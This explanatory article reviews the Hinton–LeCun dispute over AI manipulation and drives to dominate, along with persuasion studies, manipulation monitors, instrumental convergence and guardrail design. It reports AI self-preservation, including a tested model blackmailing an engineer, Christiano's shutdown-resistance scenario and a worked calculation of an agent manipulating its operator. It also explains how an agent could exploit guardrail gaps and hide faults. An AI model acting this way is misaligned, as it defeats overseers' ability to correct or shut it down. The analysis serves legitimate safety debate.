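# Hinton's argument that AI learned manipulation from us, and LeCun's reply that it lacks a motive

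## What did Hinton and LeCun say?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who did much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio. Hinton left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, to speak openly about the dangers of AI. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He left at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which works on alternatives to the language models that most of the industry builds.

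Hinton and LeCun are old friends who have disagreed in public since 2023 about whether machines more intelligent than people would take control. Hinton thinks they could. He also thinks that switching them off may not work, because they will have learned from human writing how to talk people out of it. LeCun replies that intelligence does not make a machine want to take over, and that engineers need not give it that desire.

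### How a language model learns

Hinton's worry grew out of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by numerical connections. Developers train it to predict the next word of a text. Given "the cat sat on the", it produces a probability for every word that might follow. In the first stage, pretraining, a training program runs the network over a very large body of mostly human writing and adjusts the connections so that the word that actually came next becomes a little more likely. Post-training then rewards the answers developers prefer, which turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks.

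Nobody writes rules into such a network about how to argue, flatter or lie. It learns any such ability in training, and Hinton holds that prediction alone can take a network a long way. In an interview on PBS's *Amanpour and Company*, he agreed that chatbots are a sort of autocomplete but said that really good autocomplete requires understanding what somebody is saying. He illustrated the point with a riddle on *60 Minutes* (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, because painting those would waste resources.

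The same reasoning applies to manipulation, which is persuasion by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a person instead of giving them good reasons. For example, a model that has to predict what Iago will whisper to Othello next will do better if its connections capture what Othello believes, what he fears, and which hint would work on him.

### Hinton's argument

On 2 May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper that an AI much smarter than people would be "very good at manipulation because it will have learned that from us". Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* that Hinton also said there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

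The next day, Hinton spoke by video to MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, quotes him saying that AI systems will have learned manipulation from human books, including every novel in existence and "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, from the sixteenth century, is a manual on winning and keeping power. Hinton argued that a machine with no hands could still act on the world by getting people to pull the levers. Brown's fuller account of the talk, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, includes his example that someone good at manipulation can "invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself". He was presumably thinking of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

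Hinton also explained how AI could acquire a motive. People have built-in motivations, such as finding food and staying alive, and AI does not. But he said someone would sooner or later let AI systems create their own subgoals, which are goals pursued because they help achieve another goal, and more control helps with almost any goal. That same week, he said on the PBS *NewsHour* that an AI with a perfectly reasonable goal might decide it needs more power and, having read Machiavelli, start "manipulating us into giving it more power" without anyone noticing.

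In a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS first broadcast on 8 October 2023, Scott Pelley asked Hinton what he would say to someone who argued that people could just turn AI systems off if they became malevolent. Hinton replied that the systems would be able to manipulate people because they would have learned from all the novels ever written, "all the books by Machiavelli, all the political connivances".

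Put together from these interviews, the argument runs as follows.

1. Language models learn from human writing how people manipulate one another.
2. A system more intelligent than people will manipulate them better than people can.
3. Such a system will have a reason to stay switched on, because staying on helps it to achieve its other goals.
4. So an off switch that people operate is not enough, since the system can talk those people out of using it.

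Hinton's answer to Pelley covers only the skill. Pelley had already assumed the motive by supposing that the systems had "become malevolent". When Pelley asked later in the interview why they would want to take over, Hinton was much more tentative. He said he was not claiming that it would happen, only that "it's not clear we can stop them ever wanting to". KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'* quotes him as certain about the manipulation but unsure whether the systems would have goals of their own to manipulate for. In Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, he treats the motive as something to prevent: "We have to stop them wanting control." In later talks he cited a test in which a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. He says in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*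 that the model learned this behavior from internet text, which would make human writing a source of the motive as well as the skill.

Two steps in the list need more support than Hinton gave them in 2023. The first is that a system that knows about manipulation will be good at it. A student who has read all of Machiavelli may still be a poor liar, and Hinton didn't address this difference when he said "They'll know how to do it." The second is that the system can reach the people at the switch, or people who can sway them, before they decide to use it. A chatbot that millions of people talk to every day has that access, but a model shut in a laboratory might not.

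In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton offered a simpler comparison, saying that AI systems might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. (At the same event he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, and Shein, in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*, quotes him calling that "the only good outcome".) This comparison does not rely on Machiavelli. The adult has studied no manual and need not even lie, because the child gets the candy. The adult succeeds by understanding more than the child does. The comparison therefore supports the claim that smarter systems will manipulate better, but it doesn't explain where the skill comes from or why the adult wants anything from the child.

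### LeCun's reply

LeCun first replied in MIT Technology Review, in the same week as Hinton's talks. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he completely disagreed that machines would dominate humans "simply because they are smarter". He said politics and business show that even among people, "the most dominating are definitely not the smartest".

LeCun made this argument five months before the *60 Minutes* interview, in reply to the claim that AI will take over, and it does not address manipulation. If anything, his examples leave room for Hinton's point, since a politician who rises above cleverer rivals has often done so by handling people better. LeCun also has in mind the small differences in intelligence among humans, while Hinton's remark to Tapper was about what happens when one kind of thing is far more intelligent than another.

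At a press event in Paris in June 2023, covered by Fortune (2023), LeCun called the idea of AI taking over "a projection of human nature on machines". He said AI would still run in a data center with an off switch, and that if people realise a system is not safe, "you just don't build it". Hinton and LeCun come closest to answering each other on the off switch. LeCun relied on it, and four months later Hinton explained on television why he would not. But Hinton was responding to Pelley, who presented the idea as something "someone might argue" and named nobody.

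LeCun gave his fullest statement in a 2023 post on X (formerly Twitter). He wrote that the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk is equating intelligence with dominance. In his account, evolution gave some people a drive to dominate, a desire for power or status over others for its own sake, because humans are a social species with a hierarchy. Wolves, baboons and chimpanzees have the same kind of drive. Orangutans, which do not live in social groups, lack it and are still "pretty darn smart". LeCun concluded that the drive comes from a social way of life and has nothing to do with intelligence.

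LeCun then argued that AI systems will become more intelligent than people but remain subservient, just as a political leader's staff are often smarter than the leader and mostly do not want the job. He said humans will remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* adds that he thinks survival and reproduction will not be an AI's primary goals and that people will dictate its motivations. LeCun's central promise in the post is that engineers will make AI resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

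The animals are good evidence for one part of this. If orangutans can be clever without wanting to rule one another, intelligence does not have to bring that drive with it. How engineers will produce the loyal staff member is a separate question, and LeCun often repeated his expectation about it. AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate", he wrote in a post that Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes. When WIRED asked him late in 2023 whether superintelligent computers would still need people, he said of the wish to dominate, "We'll design them not to", in an interview that AIPressRoom reposted. If LeCun is right about where such drives come from, engineers can avoid a drive to dominate by doing nothing, but they would have to build a drive to submit and check that it holds.

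Hinton has since given a reason to doubt that AI will lack such a motive by default. According to Fortune (2026), he argued in mid-2026 that human nastiness towards outsiders came from competition between warring bands of chimps, and that the race between companies to build the smartest AI is the same kind of competition. He said it will lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us". He was not addressing LeCun, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the same evolutionary story.

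The comparison with staff is also weak on manipulation. Advisers who don't want to replace a leader can still steer one by choosing what the leader hears. LeCun's post doesn't address this. Machiavelli gave a chapter of *The Prince* to choosing ministers and another to avoiding flatterers.

### The quarrel on X

In late October 2023 the argument moved to X and turned to a claim by Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain laboratory. Ng had told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring on regulation that would hurt their competitors. Hinton objected. VentureBeat reported that LeCun wrote that at least one such company, meaning his own employer, was "open sourcing AI models and not lying about AI existential risk". He then softened this, saying that some technology leaders were genuinely worried but exaggerated the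 danger and had "an unwarranted superiority complex". He thought one of their mistakes was assuming that superhuman AI was close and would have all the characteristics of current language models.

LeCun also questioned where the superhuman manipulator in Hinton's argument would come from. In posts from the same weeks, which Hugging Face hosts in a dataset, he wrote that systems built like current language models "may become highly knowledgeable but they will still be dumb". They would also remain hard to control, so his confidence rested on a different design replacing them. Another post in the dataset describes alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people want, as gradual refinement in which customers and regulators push to get rid of badly behaved systems. This would work for faults that people can see, but Hinton had told the EmTech audience that with a much smarter manipulator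 "you won't realize what's going on", in which case customers would have no reason to complain.

The debate resumed in late November. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of both men, described it in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* as a dispute over whether neural networks understand anything and how governments should regulate AI. He thought Hinton had only an intuition about understanding, and that on risk LeCun had "just a hope that everything turn out alright". That autumn LeCun posted a picture of himself with Hinton and Bengio as a reminder that people can disagree and stay good friends, but he also admitted giggling at a post that called Hinton an "ultra-leftist, world-class eccentric".

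LeCun does not appear to have replied directly to Hinton's line about Machiavelli, either in these exchanges or in his other statements of 2023. The closest he came was a later claim that people's own AI assistants will filter out other systems' attempts at persuasion. His silence is consistent with his position, because a system with no wish to stay switched on would have no reason of its own to manipulate people. But he has answered Hinton only on motive and barely addressed the claim that AI learns manipulation from human writing.

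By autumn 2026 neither man had changed his position much. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Hinton told the Guardian that people had "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" they were creating, defended his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, and signed a letter calling for international containment standards for models that can hack. LeCun was at AMI Labs, working on the kind of system he expects to replace language models. In a 2025 exchange about Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts, he still maintained that engineers can build in the right drives.

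## How good are AI systems at persuading people, and did they learn it from human writing?

In text conversations, the best AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. Hinton says they learned this skill from human writing. The experiments support the claim that AI is persuasive much better than they support Hinton's explanation, and few of them distinguish manipulation from honest argument.

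### Learning to manipulate by predicting words

In a 2025 interview quoted in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, Hinton said that the web is full of people manipulating one another, and that AI "has learned by example how to do it" through next-word prediction alone.

Everyday writing can teach this as well as *Othello* can. In an email thread, for example, a fraudster may pose as a company director and ask a clerk for an urgent payment. A network will predict such threads better if it captures that the fraudster will give a reason for haste and discourage the clerk from phoning anyone. The threads also include the clerk's replies, so the network gets practice at predicting which approach makes a clerk pay. It can draw on all of this when a later prompt casts it as the persuader.

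Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not the writing was persuasive. Next-word prediction can therefore explain why a model knows many ways to manipulate people, but not why it would pick the most effective one or do better than the people it learned from.

### Contests with human persuaders

In the same interview, Hinton cited studies in which AI was as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better when both the AI and the person could see the target's Facebook page. He probably meant *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which 820 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4. The debaters did not see Facebook pages, but some received basic details about their opponent, such as age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation, according to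 Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*.

When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that its opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81.7 percent higher than with a human debater. In terms of probability, if a human debater had a 50 percent chance of gaining agreement, GPT-4 would have about a 65 percent chance. Without the details, the odds were 21.3 percent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other early comparisons had mixed results on whether AI was more persuasive than humans, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context.

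The human persuaders in early studies often had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid theirs for success. Their main experiment involved 1,242 people, some of whom took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers, where Claude succeeded 45.7 percent of the time and humans 35.4 percent. People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2 percent of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4 percent when a human argued for wrong answers and to 55.1 percent when Claude did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, reliably outperformed humans only when arguing for wrong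 answers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with much stronger human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or AI persuader. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research on them.

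| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In another study, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the most. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more.

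### Where the advantage comes from

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come mostly from how much it wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led them by about 4 points. The debaters had been taking about a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

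This fits the results of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times more computing power in pretraining adds about 1.6 points of opinion change. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with Hinton's emphasis on Facebook pages. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equal in size differed by 3.5 points.

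The researchers also gave the models eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Telling a model to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. But telling another model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

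One part of the 2025 work bears directly on Hinton's account. The researchers trained two open models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations they had collected. Pretraining also works by imitation, but this extra round made no reliable difference. They then trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, had the persuader draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points. But the persuader had written all the candidate replies itself, so it could already produce the better ones.

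Hinton is therefore probably right that AI systems draw on human writing when they persuade people. It's less clear that they draw on the manipulation in it. A model that persuades people by making 37 claims in a conversation may owe more to encyclopedias than to writing about how to manipulate people.

### Manipulation as opposed to argument

Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) told models to persuade people to sign real petitions without revealing that aim. In the larger of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue worked least well, at 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others, which included leading people through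 increasingly firm commitments and getting them to imagine regretting their inaction. Salespeople and campaigners have written a great deal about such techniques, so this is closer to what Hinton has in mind. However, the strategies differed little in their effects, and signing a petition takes almost no effort.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured manipulation separately from its effects on people. It reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal such as turning them against a policy or steering them towards a riskier investment fund. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The other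 was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

In the policy conversations, another AI judged that 30.3 percent of replies from the version with manipulative instructions contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8 percent from the version without them. The lower figure gives some support to Hinton's argument, because it suggests that a model with a goal will sometimes try fear or guilt without being asked to.

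But the tactics did not reliably work. On policy, the two versions of the model did about equally well, though the openly manipulative one did better on some measures in finance and health. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt tended to end with less agreement, while those in which it disparaged other groups tended to end with more. These are only correlations, and a model may turn to guilt because it is already failing to persuade.

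### From a survey to an off switch

The experiments so far tested people one at a time on questions where little was at stake. An operator deciding whether to shut down an AI system is in a very different position. The operator probably knows the system might resist, may already have strong views about it, and can ask a colleague.

People with strong views are harder to persuade. In a 2024 study of more than 2,300 Americans, Harris voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Trump moved almost four points out of 100 towards him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Suspicion also makes people harder to persuade. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and most resisted the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that after people had held firm against Claude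 on an answer they were confident was wrong, they went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. An operator who had caught a system lying would presumably trust it less too.

Persuasion also fades with time. Five to ten months after the debate study, the AI's effect on participants had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is little reassurance when people are trying to shut a system down, because it might need to persuade someone for only a few hours.

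Paul Christiano described how an AI could get around a wary operator in a lecture in Toronto on 10 November 2026, one of the annual lectures that Hinton hosts. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said that an AI trying to undermine human control would be able "to recruit human allies or to play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could also spread confusion about what was happening, so that a person on the street would not know whether the problem was the AI, or a government or a company abusing it.

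In Christiano's scenario, the system needs people who will object to a shutdown or delay it, and it can look for those who are already sympathetic. The petition experiments suggest that this is easier than persuading the person who would shut it down, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on what people did was concentrated among those who supported the cause beforehand. But obstructing a government is much more demanding than signing a petition, and Christiano was describing something that could happen if an AI already wanted to escape control. The danger would also depend on who has to agree to the shutdown. A government closing down a widely used system might need the public to understand why, while a company stopping a model on its own servers does not.

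### LeCun's spam filter

In a March 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked LeCun to imagine an AI that could convince people of anything (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). LeCun replied that such a system, built by Vladimir Putin for example, would be talking to your AI assistant rather than to you. The assistant would be "at least as smart as it" and would treat the message as spam before you saw it.

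In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions with an AI adviser, such as which candidate to hire or how much access to their files to give a coding agent. In half of the tasks the adviser had a hidden goal, and people made the choice that served this goal 65.4 percent of the time, though some of them might have chosen that way anyway. When a second AI read the conversation and sent the person private warnings, the figure fell to 30.4 percent.

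These results suggest that an AI assistant can help protect people from a more capable persuader, though LeCun assumed that the assistant must be equally capable. The AI that sent the warnings was a weaker model than the adviser. In simulations where another AI played the person, warnings from a model no more capable than the one playing the person cut the adviser's success rate from 34.7 to 13.5 percent, and warnings from a model as strong as the adviser cut it to 10.8 percent. Spotting manipulation may be easier than doing it. Still, the gaps between these models are small compared with the one Hinton worries about, between people and a system far more intelligent than they are.

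The warnings also put people off good advice. When the adviser was honest, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warnings than without. LeCun's version would be stricter, because people can disregard a warning but can't read a message that a filter has hidden. A gentler assistant might only shorten the messages it passes on. If AI is more persuasive than humans because it makes more claims, shortening its messages could by itself remove much of that advantage.

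LeCun also assumes that the assistant is on your side. This is reasonable for the case he was discussing, in which a hostile government's AI tries to reach you through your own. But Hinton worries about a system that its own users want to switch off, which may be the assistant itself or a copy of the same model. In some of the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, the same model was both the manipulator and the source of the warnings, and the warnings still worked. However, the researchers had given the hidden goal only to the manipulator. If a model had acquired such a goal in training, both copies would have it, and the operator would need a filter that didn't depend on that model.

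## Does manipulation require a drive to dominate?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the AI its aim. LeCun thinks that outside an experiment, a machine will want control over people only if someone builds that desire in. Hinton thinks an ordinary task is enough to lead a system to manipulate people. If someone may switch the system off before it finishes, talking that person out of it can be the best way to get the task done, whether or not the system cares about power. LeCun replies that engineers can build in safeguards against this, and most of the disagreement is about whether those safeguards would work.

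### The argument from evolution

LeCun made his case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, which in animals is natural selection. It gave even the simplest organisms instincts to survive and reproduce. Intelligence is another useful adaptation, and it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Zador and LeCun think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors gain status. AI systems have no such ancestors, they argue, so they lack a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

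On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun said that the desire to dominate "has to be hardwired" into an intelligent system. He also rejected the comparison with clever species that displaced others, arguing that AI systems will not be a species competing with ours.

LeCun's reply is a good answer to the fear that greater intelligence alone will make a machine ambitious. A chess program can beat every human player and still do nothing to stop someone from closing it mid-game.

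The animal evidence is messier than LeCun's contrast between social species and solitary orangutans suggests. In their 2019 article, Zador and LeCun noted that male orangutans sometimes fight over females. They also wrote that male elephants fight for dominance although they live in looser groups than females, which cooperate closely and have no clear hierarchy. They concluded that dominance is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with attributing it to social life. Either explanation would still support LeCun's main point that intelligence does not cause the drive to dominate.

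### Control as a subgoal

Hinton can accept all of this, since his May 2023 argument about subgoals already assumed that AI has no built-in motivations. In *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Rogelberg (2025) reports that by August 2025 Hinton was saying smart AI systems would develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a more careful version from that September. Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, he said, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. Greater intelligence would thus prevent the misunderstanding, but Hinton said a much smarter system would still often take control "because that's the way to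 get stuff done".

An example with invented numbers shows how manipulation can follow from a harmless task. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to an AI agent, and there is a 50 percent chance that the operator will switch it off first. If the agent just does the task, its expected value (the value of the outcome multiplied by its probability) is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Now suppose the agent can try to manipulate the operator into leaving it on. This takes effort worth 1 point and works 90 percent of the time, so the chance of a shutdown falls from 50 percent to 5 percent and the expected value rises to 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. An agent that picks the option with the higher expected value will manipulate the operator, even though the calculation gives no value to power or status.

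The result depends on how persuasive the agent is. If its attempts worked only 10 percent of the time, manipulation would be worth 4.5, and the agent would do better to leave the operator alone. Manipulation is the better choice only if attempts work more than 20 percent of the time. An agent that gets better at persuading people also has more reason to do it, so its motive depends partly on its skill.

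### The 2019 debate

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, objected in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few subgoals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal.

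Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot will press the button however small the risk of being switched off, and that it needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so. He called this "a simple mathematical observation".

LeCun had five replies:

1. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to stay on.
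2. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Nobody competent would leave out a way to add further safeguards later.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine designed only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

LeCun's point about the coffee is fair for errands, but not while the robot is still on its way, or for a job that never ends, such as running a company. His points about physical attack and a second machine assume that people have decided to fight, and a system that has talked them out of fighting has no attack to defend against. So his case rests mainly on the safeguards.

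Zador objected to the example itself, saying that killing people is a risky way to protect a coffee delivery because other people will retaliate. He was right that Russell's conclusion depends on there being no penalty for pressing the button. In the invented example, persuasion takes 1 point off the agent's score. If the chance of a shutdown were only 10 percent, manipulation would be worth 8.9 points and honesty 9, so the agent would not manipulate. But Zador's objection is much stronger against violence than against manipulation, because talking takes little effort and an operator who has been persuaded does not retaliate.

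LeCun also argued that subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", since otherwise orangutans would dominate one another too. But an orangutan that forages alone has little to gain from ruling other orangutans, so the subgoal argument doesn't imply that it would try. People spend decades pursuing money, though evolution gave them no specific instinct for it. LeCun himself said in the same thread that laws work by giving people subgoals, such as not stealing, to avoid punishment, and subgoals aren't that weak if they can keep a society in order.

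In the debate, LeCun said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He offered this as proof that people fix bad objectives. Russell replied that the example supported his own point, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He also warned against using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, on systems that deal with people. If the reward is fixed, he said, such a program "will learn how to manipulate the human". If he is right, a program could learn to manipulate people without a drive to dominate and without learning it from human writing such as Machiavelli's.

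Bengio, who moderated, thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting AI's objectives right, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1 percent risk. LeCun then said he thought everyone could accept that people cannot predict every consequence of an objective, so they must be able to change it and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify. He considered this unlikely, but he was thinking of the machine's design. Even if engineers can change an objective in principle, it will stay the same if the system persuades them to leave it alone.

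### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and might well fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources.

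Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to preserve itself or acquire resources.

His point about drawbacks holds in the invented example. If persuading the operator took 5 points off the agent's score instead of 1, perhaps because a failed attempt would get the agent replaced, manipulation would be worth only 4.5 points. His result about random desires matters less here, because we know enough about what the agent is trying to do to see why it might resist a shutdown. A company has trained it to finish tasks, a user has given it one, and a shutdown would interrupt that task.

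Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity. He would like more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a serious problem for arguments that most AI systems would try to take over the world. But Hinton's claim about the off switch requires only that a system would rather finish its work than stop.

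### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's safeguards belong to a type of machine he calls objective-driven AI. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he describes the aim as systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". Such a system would use a world model to predict the results of possible plans, score those results against an objective, and carry out the best plan. Engineers could add guardrails to the objective, meaning constraints or penalties that rule out unwanted actions. LeCun's examples on the podcast were obeying humans, and disobeying them if obedience would hurt other humans.

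A large language model has no such place for a guardrail, and post-training cannot guarantee how it will answer. LeCun told Fridman that people are right to worry about this, saying "LLMs are not controllable."

But the subgoal argument applies most directly to the kind of machine LeCun wants to build instead. Russell said in 2019 that his objection covered any system that optimises a fixed, known objective. The machine's safety then depends on whether its guardrails are good enough.

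Suppose engineers in the invented example add a penalty of 5 points for manipulation. If the guardrail always detects manipulation, manipulating is worth 3.5 points and the agent stays honest. If it detects only half the cases, the expected penalty is 2.5, manipulating is worth 6, and the agent manipulates again. The guardrail has to detect more than 70 percent of cases to keep the agent honest.

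| Guardrail with a penalty of 5 | Value of staying honest | Value of manipulating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every case | 5 | 3.5 |
| Recognises 70 percent of cases | 5 | 5 |
| Recognises half of cases | 5 | 6 |
| Recognises every case, but the task is worth 100 | 50 | 89 |

Engineers could raise the penalty. If it were 50 points and the task were worth 10, the guardrail would need to detect only a little over 7 percent of manipulation. But guardrails also flag some honest warnings as manipulation, and an agent that faces a huge penalty each time may stop giving warnings, including ones the operator needs.

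A worse problem is that the 70 percent figure assumes the agent can't tell which attempts the guardrail will miss. If it can, an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan will favour those attempts. Even if the guardrail recognised 99 out of 100 kinds of manipulation, the agent would use the hundredth, whatever the size of the penalty. Bengio raised this general concern in 2019, saying that smarter agents find it easier to exploit gaps in their objectives.

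Manipulation is also hard to define in terms a machine can check. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives some of LeCun's examples of simple guardrails, such as not running people over and not swinging a robot arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. A sensor can detect where the knife is, but whether a sentence manipulates someone depends on what the system knows, what it leaves out and how the listener will take it. Even "obey humans" is no protection by itself, because an agent that talks its operator into letting it continue is obeying when it continues.

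### Jet engines and hidden faults

LeCun expects that systems will sometimes do something unexpected because a guardrail was wrong, and that people will then correct the guardrail. He told Fridman that there is no single solution and no mathematical proof of safety. His favourite comparison is with jet engines, which became very reliable through decades of fine-tuning, without anyone discovering a general principle of jet engine safety. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI today to worry about jet engine safety in 1920. He accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, but says they will not wipe out humanity.

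Like his earlier appeal to customers and regulators, this works only for faults that people can see. Unlike an engine that fails on a test stand, an agent that has manipulated its operator has a reason to hide the fault, because the operator might switch it off on finding out. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if people punish only the power-seeking they observe during training, they may reward systems that seek power discreetly. Suppose a model uses ten manipulative techniques and its testers notice six. Training might remove those six and leave the other four, which the next round of tests would also miss.

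Hinton expects the problem to get worse as AI improves. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

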